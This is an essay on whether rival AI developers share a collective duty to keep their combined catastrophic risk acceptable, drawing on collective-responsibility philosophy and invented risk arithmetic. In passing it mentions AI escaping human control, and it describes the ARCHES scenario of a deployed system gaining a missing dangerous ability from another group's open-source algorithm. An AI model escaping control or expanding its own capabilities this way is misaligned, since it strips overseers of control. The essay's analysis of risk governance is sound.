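# Do AI developers jointly owe a duty to keep their total risk acceptable?

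## Several developers, small separate risks, and nobody in charge of the total

A handful of companies, known interchangeably as developers or laboratories, train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Many researchers think these models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping somebody build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The total risk is the chance that at least one developer's work causes a catastrophe. Every developer adds to this risk, but no single developer controls it.

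The developers are rivals and, unlike a company with a board, have no common way of making decisions. If their total risk is too high, it seems natural to say that they ought to reduce it, but philosophers disagree about whether a group like this can owe a duty at all, and about what each member must do if it can't.

In practice, each developer manages its own risk. Twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In the textbook procedure described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares the estimate with a level it chose beforehand. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. Developers have mostly set thresholds for model capabilities instead, since these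 are easier to measure than risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. Filling those gaps would help, but each framework would still cover only one company's risk.

The same goes for a stricter proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Outside assessors would judge how much existential risk each company runs, and no company could run more than, say, 1% a month. If their risks are independent, three companies at that cap would together run a risk of almost 3% a month, or about 30% over a year.

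The Centre for Future Generations, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, examined nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable. No agency decides this for the combined risk from AI developers. Six of them signed a White House accord in September 2026, but its commitments are voluntary, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

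### Five developers and a limit of 1%

An invented case makes the difficulty exact. Five developers each run a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The most that would be acceptable from all of them together is 1% a year. Their risks are independent, so whether one developer's work goes wrong has no bearing on whether another's does. (None of these numbers is an estimate of anything real.)

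A year passes safely only if all five get through it. Each does so with probability 0.995, so all five do with probability 0.995⁵, or about 0.975. The total risk is therefore 1 − 0.995⁵, about 2.5%, two and a half times the limit. The same calculation gives the total for other choices the developers might make:

| What the developers do | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| All five carry on at 0.5% | about 2.5% |
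| One cuts to 0.2%, four carry on | about 2.2% |
| One stops altogether, four carry on | about 2.0% |
| Two stop altogether, three carry on | about 1.5% |
| Four cut to 0.2%, one carries on | about 1.3% |
| All five cut to 0.2% | just under 1% |

Each developer's own risk of 0.5% is well within the 1% limit, but no developer can bring the total within that limit alone. If one shut down, the total would still be twice the acceptable level. All five could meet the limit together by reducing their risks, without any of them stopping. The total would also just meet the limit if three of them shut down completely, but that is a lot to ask of three companies when a cut by all five would be enough.

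The example leaves out two things. One is that rivals react, whereas the table holds them fixed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger of a catastrophe. Each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard its speed adds. When one laboratory in the model slows to the pace that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way. In other models, rivals could speed up instead.

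The other omission is dependence between the risks. If the same technical mistake could cause a catastrophe at several developers, their catastrophes tend to coincide, and the chance of at least one is between 0.5% and 2.5%. There is also a kind of danger that no developer's separate figure includes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine that one group deploys a powerful AI system that is safe only because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, a second group releases an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system finds it and uses it to gain the missing ability, so neither group alone built the dangerous system. Five honest risk assessments, one per company, could all miss a case like this, and the true total risk would then be higher than the total calculated from them.

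### Duties, and what an agent can do

A duty is something an agent must do, while responsibility, as most of the philosophical literature uses the word, concerns who answers for what has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) defines the collective kind in terms of causing harm and deserving blame for it. An agent can breach a duty without being responsible for any harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* recounts a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in which many people drive home drunk and one of them hits somebody. They are all at fault for driving drunk, but only the one who had the accident is guilty of the injury. Similarly, five developers might all breach a duty about risk in a year when nothing goes wrong, and if something does go wrong, perhaps only one of them caused it.

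The distinction matters because the older objections mostly target blame. H. D. Lewis, writing in 1948, called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it condemns people for what others did. Even if he is right, five developers could still have a duty concerning next year's risk. The objection that a group cannot make choices, and so cannot be at fault, also applies to duties.

Duties are also limited by what an agent is able to do, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". Somebody who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though they may well have a duty to shout for help. Similarly, none of the five developers can hold the total risk under 1% by itself, so none has a duty to hold it there. Each can do other things, such as cut its own risk or propose terms to the rest. Only the five together can meet the limit, in the sense that some combination of actions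 open to them would do it. Philosophers dispute whether that is enough to count as an ability when nobody is in a position to choose the combination.

Given this arithmetic, keeping the total risk acceptable seems morally required, but no single developer has a duty to ensure it. The obvious candidate for that duty is the group of developers, but the group may not be able to have duties at all.

### Group agents and unorganized groups

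A group agent is a group with a procedure for forming goals and making decisions as a group. States and companies are the standard examples. Peter French, a philosopher who wrote about corporate responsibility in the 1980s, called such organizations conglomerates and contrasted them with aggregates, such as a crowd at the scene of an accident. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conglomerate has internal rules for making decisions and admitting members, and it keeps its identity when its members change.

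A laboratory passes this test easily. It has a board and a chief executive, it can adopt a safety policy one year and weaken it the next, and it remains the same company after half its staff have left. The five laboratories together do not pass, because a vote of three can't bind the other two and no office can decide for all five. A set of agents with no common procedure for deciding is an unorganized group. Its members may be group agents, as the laboratories are, or individual people, like the bystanders in Virginia Held's 1970 example who fail to help a trapped man.

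The laboratories may have closer ties than a crowd of strangers, though. Larry May, another philosopher of collective responsibility, described an intermediate case, the putative group, which has no decision procedure yet but has enough leadership and solidarity to set one up. A few large companies whose leaders can telephone each other might fit that description, even though they are rivals. One expert in a 2026 survey of AI risks suggested that developers could found a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own, and use it to police each other and set minimum standards for the industry. That would give them a decision procedure, at least for the matters the mutual covered.

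### Two readings of "the developers ought to keep the risk down"

Sentences about groups are often ambiguous, because they can describe each member or the group as a whole. "The guests wore hats" is true because each guest wore one, while "The guests filled the hall" is true only of the guests together.

"The developers ought to keep the risk down" can mean two things. It may mean that each developer ought to do something, such as hold its own risk at or below some figure. Or it may mean that the developers together ought to keep the total under 1%. On the second reading there is a single duty, and a list of the five companies' separate duties does not capture it.

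These requirements are different, because either can be met without the other. Suppose that in the running example each developer's duty is to stay at or below 0.5%. Then all five comply, but the total is 2.5%, which is over the limit. Suppose instead that each ought to cut to 0.2%, and that four cut to 0.1% while the fifth stays at 0.5%. The total is then about 0.9%, which is within the limit even though the fifth developer has not done what it ought to do.

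Individual allowances could be set so that they add up to an acceptable total, 0.2% each in this case, but somebody has to decide whether a large developer gets the same allowance as a small one, and what happens to the allowances when a sixth company enters. Five developers could each answer these questions conscientiously and still arrive at allowances that add up to far too much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that almost everyone writing on collective responsibility accepts it when it means only the sum of what members did, but that they disagree sharply about responsibility that goes beyond the members' contributions. Claims about duty divide in much the same way. Hardly anyone would deny that a developer has duties about its own conduct, but it is controversial whether developers also share a joint duty that goes beyond those individual ones.

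### What experts estimated, and whom they held responsible

Estimates of the real danger rest mainly on expert judgement, and they vary a good deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large recent set from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. For each of 24 types of AI risk that fell within their expertise, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

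Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. It rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%, and put competitive dynamics, the danger that racing developers or states release unsafe systems, at 16.6%. In a second scenario, where companies and governments take pragmatic and cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, and no risk fell below 5%.

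These numbers are probably too high. Some participants had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. A $100 billion loss is also far less severe than human extinction. More importantly for this question, the figures are for types of risk rather than developers, so they don't show any company's share. They also don't give a total. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but the study did not assess that joint probability, and its catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

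The panel also rated how responsible each group was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high on most. Members of the public and others who are only affected by AI got 2 or 3, although the panel judged them among the most vulnerable.

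That is a strong verdict against treating the total as nobody's business, but it is weaker evidence of a duty than it first appears. The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked experts for a single rating. An expert who gave developers a 5 might have meant that they ought to act, that they have the skills to act, or that their products cause the harm. The experts also rated developers as a type of actor, so the rating could mean that each company must do its part or that the companies must together keep the risk down. The study does identify the danger of leaving this vague, which is that "responsibility shared across many actors becomes responsibility held by none".

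Some evidence suggests that expert opinion has not changed what companies say in public. In a follow-up, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) coded public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Companies in the roles that the panel had judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among general-purpose AI developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Almost no company of any kind mentioned competitive dynamics. The sample leaves out several leading developers whose shares were not listed, and a company may be managing a risk that its annual report doesn't mention.

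Philosophers have given four main answers to who owes what in a case like that of the five developers. On the most individualist answer, each developer has a duty only to respond as well as it can to what the others do, and there is no further duty about the total. A bolder view is that the unorganized group itself has a duty to keep the total risk acceptable, even though it has no procedure for deciding to do so. Others say that the developers hold this duty jointly, without forming a further agent. And some deny that the group can owe anything until it is organized, but hold that each developer has its own duty to help turn it into a group that can act as an agent.

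## The view that each developer owes only its own best response to the others

A duty is meant to guide someone's choice. OpenAI and Anthropic can each choose to delay a model, but nobody chooses for both, so a duty addressed to the pair would guide no one. Individualists conclude that only the separate companies have duties here. On their view, each developer should work out what the others will do, including how they would react to its own conduct, and then do whatever has the best results. The philosopher Stephanie Collins holds a similar view about groups whose members share no goals.

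"Best" here means best for everybody, although economists usually use "best response" to mean the one that benefits the responder most. On this view, a developer that makes a catastrophe more likely to gain market share is acting wrongly, even if its rivals are doing the same.

Derek Parfit (1988) adopted a similar position in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft that withdrew his earlier book's claim that to judge some acts we must look at the effects of what people do together. He argued that only individuals actually make decisions, and that people credit a group with a decision according to certain rules. Taken literally, this would mean that companies don't make decisions either, but an individualist can make an exception for group agents.

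The view has several strengths. It is always clear who must act. For example, if OpenAI ought to have tested a model for another month, the complaint is against OpenAI, not the industry. Nobody has to make demands of a group that cannot respond. The view also requires each developer to consider what its rivals will actually do. A developer that instead did whatever would be best if every developer did it might let its most reckless competitor take the lead, and Parfit warns that ignoring what other people will in fact do can be disastrous.

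### Regan's two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, showed that a group of agents can fail to do the best it could even when every agent in it does its best. He began the book as an act-utilitarian, someone who thinks that each person should do the act with the best consequences in the circumstances.

Regan imagines a world with only two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button that he can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The value of the resulting state of the world depends on them both:

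| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

These values are for the world as a whole, so Whiff and Poof have no conflict of interest. If neither pushes, Whiff has done the best he can, because pushing alone would have lowered the value from 6 to 0, and the same is true of Poof. Both have acted rightly by act-utilitarian standards, yet they have ended up with 6 when they could have had 10 by both pushing. If both had pushed, they would also have acted rightly. Regan uses the term "indeterminacy" for the fact that both patterns of behaviour satisfy the rule even though one is much better than the other.

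If a group achieves the best result open to it, each member has done the best it could given what the others did, because otherwise that member could have produced a better result. But every member can do the best it can given what the others do without the group achieving the best result. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, traces such cases back to a 1965 article by Allan Gibbard. According to Regan, people want a moral theory to be good for each person to follow alone and good for everyone to follow together, but act-utilitarianism guarantees only the first.

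### Two developers that both want the risk to be low

AI developers could find themselves in the same position. Suppose there are only two, A and B, and that both care about nothing except keeping the total risk down. (These are invented numbers again.) Each can race or be careful. A racing developer normally runs a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a careful one runs 0.2%. But racing includes taking up any customers, staff and computing power that a rival lets go, so a developer that races against a careful rival expands, and its risk rises to 0.9%. If the risks are independent, the totals are roughly these:

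| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| A races | 1.1% | 1.0% |

If B is racing, A should race too, because being careful would cut A's own risk by 0.3 percentage points but raise B's by 0.4, taking the total from 1.0% to 1.1%. If B is careful, A should be careful, because racing would raise the total from 0.4% to 1.1%. The same goes for B. So when both race, each is keeping the total risk as low as it can given what the other is doing, but the total is two and a half times what it would be if both were careful.

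These two developers would each gladly be careful if the other were, so greed is not the problem. By contrast, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) models AI development as a race in which each developer gains by racing, whatever the others do.

The example does depend on the rival's expansion, though. If B's risk stayed at 0.5% when A became careful, A's care alone would bring the total down to 0.7%, and A ought to be careful whatever B did. B would be in the same position, so if each followed the individualist rule separately, the total would fall to 0.4% without a group duty. This also applies to the earlier example of five developers, which held rivals fixed. If they cared only about the total, each would cut its risk to 0.2% on its own. In Gan's model, rivals slow down a little when one laboratory does, so a concerned laboratory also has a reason to slow down alone.

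Parfit compares these cases to a landscape in which higher ground means a better outcome. On a slope, each person can improve things alone by walking uphill. In a flat valley, one person's step makes no difference. On a lower peak, any step a person takes alone leads down, although everyone could reach the summit by moving together. Two racing developers are on a slope if one becoming careful would raise the other's risk to less than about 0.8%, in a flat valley if it would raise it to exactly that, and on a lower peak if it would raise it further. Parfit thinks flat valleys are harmless in practice, because trying for the summit from there does no harm and might work if others try too. The hard case for individualists is therefore the lower peak, and whether real developers are on one depends on how much more risk a rival takes when a company becomes careful.

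### Wrongs that no single agent commits

When both developers race, something seems to have gone wrong that a list of their separate duties leaves out. Discussing cases of this general kind in *Group morality* (1987), Frank Jackson insists, in a passage Dietz quotes, that "something wrong is *done*" in them and that it would be a mistake to think of them as natural misfortunes, like a flood. The two developers' 1.0% risk is not a natural misfortune either, because they produced it and together had an alternative that neither had alone.

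Jackson therefore judged group acts separately from the individual acts that make them up, and argued that a group act can be wrong even when none of those individual acts is. But he also proposed that if a group act is right, each member's contribution to it is right. Dietz objects that members can have reasons the group doesn't share. For example, two people might be about to rescue two strangers when one learns that their own child is in danger elsewhere. Perhaps the pair ought to save the strangers, but the parent ought to save the child.

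In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) turned the dispute into a question of logic. Their model has a finite number of agents, each with a list of available actions. Each combination of all the agents' actions is either ideal or not ideal under a single moral code. A group's action is a combination of its members' actions. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever outsiders do, and better in at least one case. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. An agent or group ought to bring something about if all its optimal actions guarantee it.

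A group of two can have an obligation that neither member has individually. Angela and Bob can save a drowning person if they both swim out or if they both take a motorized dinghy, but if they split up, the person drowns. Both of the pair's optimal actions guarantee the rescue, so the pair ought to save the person. Angela, considered alone, has no such obligation. Each of her options works only if Bob chooses the same one, so neither option dominates the other and neither guarantees a rescue. The same is true for Bob.

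Tamminga and Hindriks also show that the inference fails in the other direction, since a member can have an obligation that the group lacks. In *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021) proved that no statement in a well-established logic of individual actions, abilities and obligations, however complicated, can express that a group acts permissibly.

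According to Tamminga and Hindriks, a group's obligation does give each member a "member obligation" to carry out their part of a plan that the group has adopted. If Angela and Bob agree to swim, Angela has a member obligation to swim. She would breach it by taking the dinghy, even though either choice satisfies her individual obligation. Tamminga and Hindriks deny that this is just one more individual duty, because Angela can only work out what it is by starting from what the pair ought to do.

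These proofs don't settle whether the developers as a group owe anything. Tamminga and Hindriks count any set of people as a group and define what a group ought to do in the same way as what a person ought to do, so they assume from the start that strangers can have an obligation together. An individualist can accept every theorem and reply that the group formula only describes which combinations of acts would be ideal. The model is also limited to a single moment, and it sorts outcomes only into ideal and not ideal. If the only ideal outcome for the two developers is that both are careful, then 1.0% and 1.1% are equally non-ideal, and a developer does no harm in the model by being careful alone. Each developer would then have an individual obligation to be careful, and meeting those obligations would get them to 0.4%. The drowning case more closely matches two developers that must choose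 between incompatible safety standards, either of which would work if both adopted it.

### Predicting, persuading and promising

Parfit was willing to say that two people can together act wrongly although each acts rightly, if "wrongly" means wrongly in light of all the facts. He denied that anybody needs this claim when deciding what to do. An agent has to decide by the evidence about what others will do, and Parfit thinks this is easy in Regan's case. One outcome is better than all the others, and each person can expect the other to aim for it, so both push. Even if Whiff thought Poof equally likely to push or not, pushing would have an expected value of 5 and not pushing only 3. The same reasoning favours care in the developer example. If A thinks B equally likely to race or be careful, the expected total risk is 0.75% if A is careful and 1.05% if A races. Being careful gives the lower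 expected total as long as the chance that B will be careful is above one in eight.

Regan had already considered the argument from equal odds and thought it worked only by luck. If we change one number, so that the world is worth 5 when Whiff alone pushes, then by the same reasoning Whiff will push and Poof will not. They get 5, which is worse than if neither had pushed. A bigger problem for applying Parfit's answer to AI is that his two agents know they share a single aim, whereas a laboratory has plenty of evidence that its rivals want to win. If a laboratory in the example concludes from such evidence that the chance of its rival taking care is below one in eight, the individualist advises it to race. Companies do argue that they should build dangerous technology because others will build it anyway.

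The individualist's better reply is that a developer can do more than race or be careful. It can also talk to its rival, publish terms, or promise to be careful if the rival is. Regan himself counts how others would respond to an agent as part of that agent's circumstances, so a duty to do one's best already covers these acts. Suppose a proposal has a 10% chance of moving both developers from racing to care and otherwise changes nothing. It lowers the expected total risk from 1.0% to 0.94%, so a developer that never made it has not done its best. In many realistic cases where two developers race, then, at least one breached an ordinary individual duty earlier, by not trying to reach an agreement.

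I think this reply covers most of the gap, but Regan doubted that even a free opportunity to make an agreement would close it.

Suppose Whiff and Poof agree to push. Each should keep the agreement if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it. So if both break it, each still does their best given what the other does. The agreement helps only if it changes what they expect of each other, and the rule of doing one's best does not ensure that it will. Regan accepts that agreements work where people generally keep them. He objects that the solution then depends on an existing practice of keeping agreements, which individualists can welcome but their rule does not guarantee.

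The appeal to persuasion also fails in Dietz's case of two stubborn agents, each of whom would stick to the worse option whatever the other said. An earlier suggestion would not have helped, so the individualist cannot fault either agent for failing to make one. The individualist can still criticize their motives, or say that the world would be better if they both acted differently. Dietz finds both replies too weak, because it seems obvious that the two should not act as they do, and not merely that they should be better people.

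Robert Goodin, another philosopher, worries that unwilling people can release each other from obligation in this way. Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, responds that each member of a group with an obligation must at least stand ready to act if the others will. He imagines the emperor Caligula's bodyguards, who could kill him together but can't safely conspire. No guard has to strike first, since a failed attempt would be horrible for whoever began it, but a guard who would not join in has done wrong. Regan's own theory also requires willingness. Each agent should find out who else will co-operate and then do its part in the best plan available to those who will. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that if Poof refuses, Whiff should leave his button alone too, and only Poof has failed to do what the theory requires. An individualist might like to demand the same readiness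 of developers, but the rule of doing what has the best results gives a developer no reason to be ready when both are stubborn, because one developer's readiness would change nothing.

Dietz concludes that groups have reasons of their own, but that these don't always matter to their members. He argues that when others are willing to agree on a plan, a group's general reasons to do good never change what any one member ought to do. For instance, if a developer's care would help to prevent a catastrophe, the developer already has that reason to be careful, and counting the same benefit again as the group's reason adds nothing. Other kinds of reasons can make a difference on his account, including those that come from a promise the group has made.

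## The view that the unorganized group itself has the duty

Dietz's two stubborn agents each act as well as they can, yet together they seem to do something they shouldn't. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases the group itself has failed in a duty, even though it has no way of making decisions. They usually start from Virginia Held's 1970 paper "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" Her random collections are unorganized groups, such as people who happen to share a subway car.

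### Held's strangers

In her best-known case, a few passengers who don't know one another watch a bully beat up a defenceless person, and nobody intervenes. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, makes the bully much stronger than any one passenger. Anyone who intervened alone would get hurt, but two passengers together could stop him. This version is closer to the AI developers' position, because none of them can keep the total risk down alone.

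In another of Held's cases, several strangers find a victim whom none of them can rescue alone. The victim bleeds to death while they argue about how to carry out the rescue.

Held begins with the requirements for blaming an individual, one of which is that the person was aware of what they were doing. Somebody who throws a bomb through a window is responsible for killing the occupant even if they thought nobody was home, but somebody who rings a doorbell without knowing that it will set off a bomb is not. Held thinks a random collection of people can also meet this requirement. We can truthfully say that the passengers know an attack is going on without being able to say what each of them noticed, and without believing in a group mind.

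The passengers also have no method for deciding what to do as a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Held accepts that this makes them harder to blame than an organized group. But on the train, any reasonable person can see that the passengers should restrain the attacker, so they don't need to deliberate. Held concludes that when it is obvious what must be done, a random collection of people can be responsible for not doing it.

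The arguing rescuers know that the victim needs help, but not which way of helping is best. They need a way to decide, and they could find one, for instance by letting one person give orders. Held concludes that when the right action is unclear, a random collection may not be responsible for failing to take it, but can still be responsible for "failing to transform itself into an organized group".

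Stanley Bates objected in 1971 that these groups are hardly random. Their members face the same problem and can talk to each other, so they already have an informal way of deciding. His objection is fair against anyone who wants to blame arbitrary sets of people, but it does little to excuse AI developers, because they can talk to each other too.

### From blame to duty

Held was writing about responsibility, but the question about developers is about duty. The usual link between the two is that blame presupposes a duty. We can't blame a lifeguard for staying on the beach unless she ought to have gone into the water. Likewise, if the passengers as a group are to blame for not stopping the attack, then they ought, as a group, to have stopped it. Schwenkenbecher, in *Collective inaction*, agrees that before we blame a set of agents for failing to act, we have to establish that they ought to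 have acted, all things considered.

People do blame groups like this. Knudsen (2023), in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*, points out that we sometimes blame "aberrant groups", which lack one or more of the capacities of a rational agent. This is some evidence for Held's view, although a common practice can be mistaken.

Niels de Haan rejects the step from blame to duty in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties* (2020). He argues that a group that is not an agent can be responsible for a wrong without having breached any duty of its own, because when its members breach their own duties, the result can be a wrong for which only the group is responsible. Suppose each of five developers has a duty to report its risk honestly, but each reports a figure that is too low, so nobody notices that the total has passed the acceptable limit. No single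 company hid the total, so perhaps only the five together are responsible for hiding it, even though the only duty breached was each company's own duty to report honestly.

If de Haan is right, Held could be correct about blame and the developers might still have no group duty. A defender of group duties would then have to argue for them directly. Björnsson does something like this by extending an account of individual responsibility to responsibility that several people share, and then giving a similarly structured account of shared obligation. Political philosophers also discuss duties of this kind. *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group* (de Haan and Schwenkenbecher 2024) describes a "Simple View" on which the citizens of a country have a collective duty to create just institutions, and each citizen has a duty to do their part.

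### May and Tännsjö on looser groups

Larry May extended Held's idea to what he called loosely structured groups. He distinguished between collective omission, where a group chooses not to act, and collective inaction, where people who could have acted as a group simply don't. If five developers met and agreed to set no limit on their total risk, that would be a collective omission. If they never discussed a limit, that would be collective inaction. May thinks a group can be responsible in both cases.

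May also thinks that harmful attitudes can be enough to unite a group. Racism does much of its damage because many people accept it, and May argues that this can make white Americans collectively responsible for the oppression of black Americans. A similar argument might apply to AI companies that each rush development because they believe the others will rush anyway. Each company's conduct gives the others more reason to believe this, so the shared belief helps produce the danger.

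Torbjörn Tännsjö goes further still. He is willing to treat any set of people as a collective agent, as Petersson (2007) explains in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*. The group's action is the sum of what its members do, and its beliefs and desires are just theirs, listed together. Tännsjö also compares collective responsibility to strict liability, the legal rule that people must answer for damage they caused even if they were not at fault. On this view, it could be fair to punish a group for a disaster that nobody in it intended.

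Petersson objects that strict liability is mostly meant to compensate victims and prevent harm, and deliberately sets guilt aside. A law could make all five developers pay into a compensation fund after a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. That might be a good law, but it wouldn't show that all five had done wrong.

He also points out that a list of the members' attitudes doesn't determine what the group would decide. Suppose three developers each think they should cut their risks together only if the total is too high and a joint cut would work:

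| Developer | Is the total too high? | Would a joint cut work? | Should we cut together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |

If they vote on the two reasons, each reason wins by two to one and they cut, but if they vote directly on whether to cut, the proposal loses by two to one. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, so the group's decision depends on how it votes as well as on what its members believe.

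### What the strangers have to know

Held thinks that if a group is responsible, then every member is, though "perhaps, in significantly different proportions". Schmid disagrees. A passenger who responds to an attack by calling the police and asking everyone in the car for help, but gets no response, isn't to blame at all. That passenger still belongs to the group that failed to stop the attack, because the others should have acted *with* them. The group's failure is therefore not a sum of individual failures in which everybody has a share.

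It is also hard to say what each passenger would be responsible for. None of them could have subdued the bully alone, and no one is morally required to try. Each could be responsible for not trying to organize the others, but the main complaint is surely that they let the attack go on, not that they failed to organize.

But how can the failure belong to the group if the group isn't an agent? Schmid discusses a case from Sara Rachel Chant in which three gunmen each point a gun at one of the others while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave it the last sip from his flask, but a man who lowers his gun may well get shot. Chant says the three are collectively responsible for the child's death, but none is individually responsible. This case is more like an AI race than the subway car is, because the gunmen themselves make it dangerous for any of them to help.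 Schmid finds the case striking, but he thinks Chant hasn't explained what makes the failure the group's.

In *Holding Random Collections Collectively Responsible*, Schmid (2017) argues that a random collection is responsible if its members "should have known what they should be doing". He means knowledge in the first person plural, of the form "we should be stopping this". To illustrate, he imagines passengers looking out at an unlit train on the next track. They see an attack and are outraged that the people in the other train do nothing, but they are actually looking at a reflection of their own car. They know that those passengers ought to help, but they don't know that *they* are those passengers. Such knowledge normally requires joint attention, which means roughly that they are all aware of the attack together.

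An AI company could make the same mistake as these passengers by warning the public about a reckless race while seeing only its rivals as racing.

At a seminar in Belgrade, the philosopher Miljana Milojević objected to Schmid that if the passengers never form a group, no agent exists that could have had the duty to stop the attack, so the passengers can only have had a duty to form a group. Schmid replied that people who attend to the attack together are a simple kind of agent even before they organize. Someone who thinks an agent must be able to make choices will not accept this, however much the passengers know. Bill Wringe, who also defends group duties, replies instead that a group can hold a duty while its members are the ones who must respond to it.

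### Petersson's girder

Petersson agrees with Held that an unorganized group can sometimes be to blame, but he sets a stricter condition. He is concerned with blame that justifies sanctions. Sanctions against a group fall on its members, so he wants a way to distinguish members who deserve them from innocent bystanders. Suppose somebody is trapped under a girder that any two people could lift. Every pair of people in the world has failed to lift it, but it would be absurd to blame every pair.

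Petersson thinks a group can be to blame only if its members saw it as something that could act on the world as a unit, and acted as they did because of how they thought about its options. In his example, only two people know about the trapped victim, and the victim dies. If the two were unable to communicate, neither they nor the pair are to blame. If one or both refused to think about what they could do together, whoever refused is individually to blame. Petersson thinks the pair itself might be to blame only if they both thought about it and agreed to heave at the same moment, but argued over whether to heave on "three" or on "ten" until it was too late.

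This gives a strange result if we use it as a test of duty. Five developers that negotiated a joint limit and then disagreed about the details could have failed as a group, but five that refused to discuss a limit could not. Developers could therefore avoid a group duty by never thinking about what they might do together. Petersson can reply that they would gain nothing, since each would be individually at fault for refusing. But the total risk would be just as high, and the group would have had no duty to reduce it.

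The best response to Petersson separates failing to do something from deserving blame for it. Schwenkenbecher describes two sisters, Hannah and Mona. Hannah sings her part of a duet at a family dinner, but it never occurs to Mona to join in. The sisters fail to sing the duet, even though Hannah does not fail to sing her part. In Schwenkenbecher's view, a group can fail to bring something about if there was a significant probability that some combination of acts open to its members would have brought it about, and each member had sufficient reason to contribute. The members need not have thought of themselves as a group. She leaves open whether anybody deserves blame.

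Petersson could then be right about blame, and the developers could still have a group duty that doesn't depend on how they think of themselves. This response relies on a generous idea of what a group can do. Petersson would say that two people who cannot communicate are unable to act as a unit, even if some combination of their movements would lift the girder.

### How developers differ from bystanders

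AI developers have fewer excuses than Held's passengers. Petersson doubts that the whole population of a country could be to blame for not overthrowing a dictator, because many of them may not know that it is possible and the regime may prevent them from communicating. A handful of AI companies can't make these excuses, since their leaders know who the others are and six companies have already signed the White House accord. They also have months or years to organize, while the passengers have a few minutes. Because they study the dangers of their own models, they would find it hard to plead ignorance.

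The biggest difference is that the developers create the danger. The passengers did nothing to start the attack, so any duty they have is a duty to rescue. Most people think the duty not to endanger others is stricter. We might excuse a passenger who stays seated for fear of a broken arm, but we would not usually let a company go on endangering people because it would lose customers if it stopped.

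This makes the developers' duties more demanding, but it doesn't show that any of those duties belongs to the group. It helps the individualist, who can tell each developer to reduce the risk it creates, whereas no passenger had a dangerous activity to give up. The case for a group duty depends on the total risk that remains after each company has done what it individually ought to do. In the invented example, that risk is still well over the limit.

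Some differences make Held's argument harder to apply to AI developers. The passengers don't compete with each other, whereas a developer that holds back may lose business to one that doesn't. That makes joint action less likely, but it is a poor excuse for never proposing it. The group is also less fixed than the passengers in a subway car between stations, because a new company can start training powerful models at any time. When one does, it is uncertain whether the same group still has the duty. Finally, Schmid's theory is about people who are aware of something together. The leaders of five companies can be aware of a danger together, but it is not obvious that the companies can. Petersson's condition is easier for companies to meet, because a company can adopt a policy based on what the whole industry could do.

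### Is it obvious what the developers should do?

If it were obvious what the developers had to do, Held's argument would imply that they could be responsible as a group for not doing it. The invented example gave a known total risk and a known limit, but real developers have agreed on neither.

AI developers and their critics also disagree about the remedy. Some critics want the developers to pause, that is, to stop training more powerful models for a time. Others favour pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Others would continue and rely on better safeguards, often because they fear that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead. Informed people hold all three positions, so it is hard to argue that any reasonable person can see that the developers must pause.

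Some smaller steps may still be obvious. People who want to continue need a credible estimate of the combined risk to show that it is low enough, and people who want to slow down need one to know by how much. The developers might therefore have a group duty to produce that estimate, even if they have no group duty to pause.

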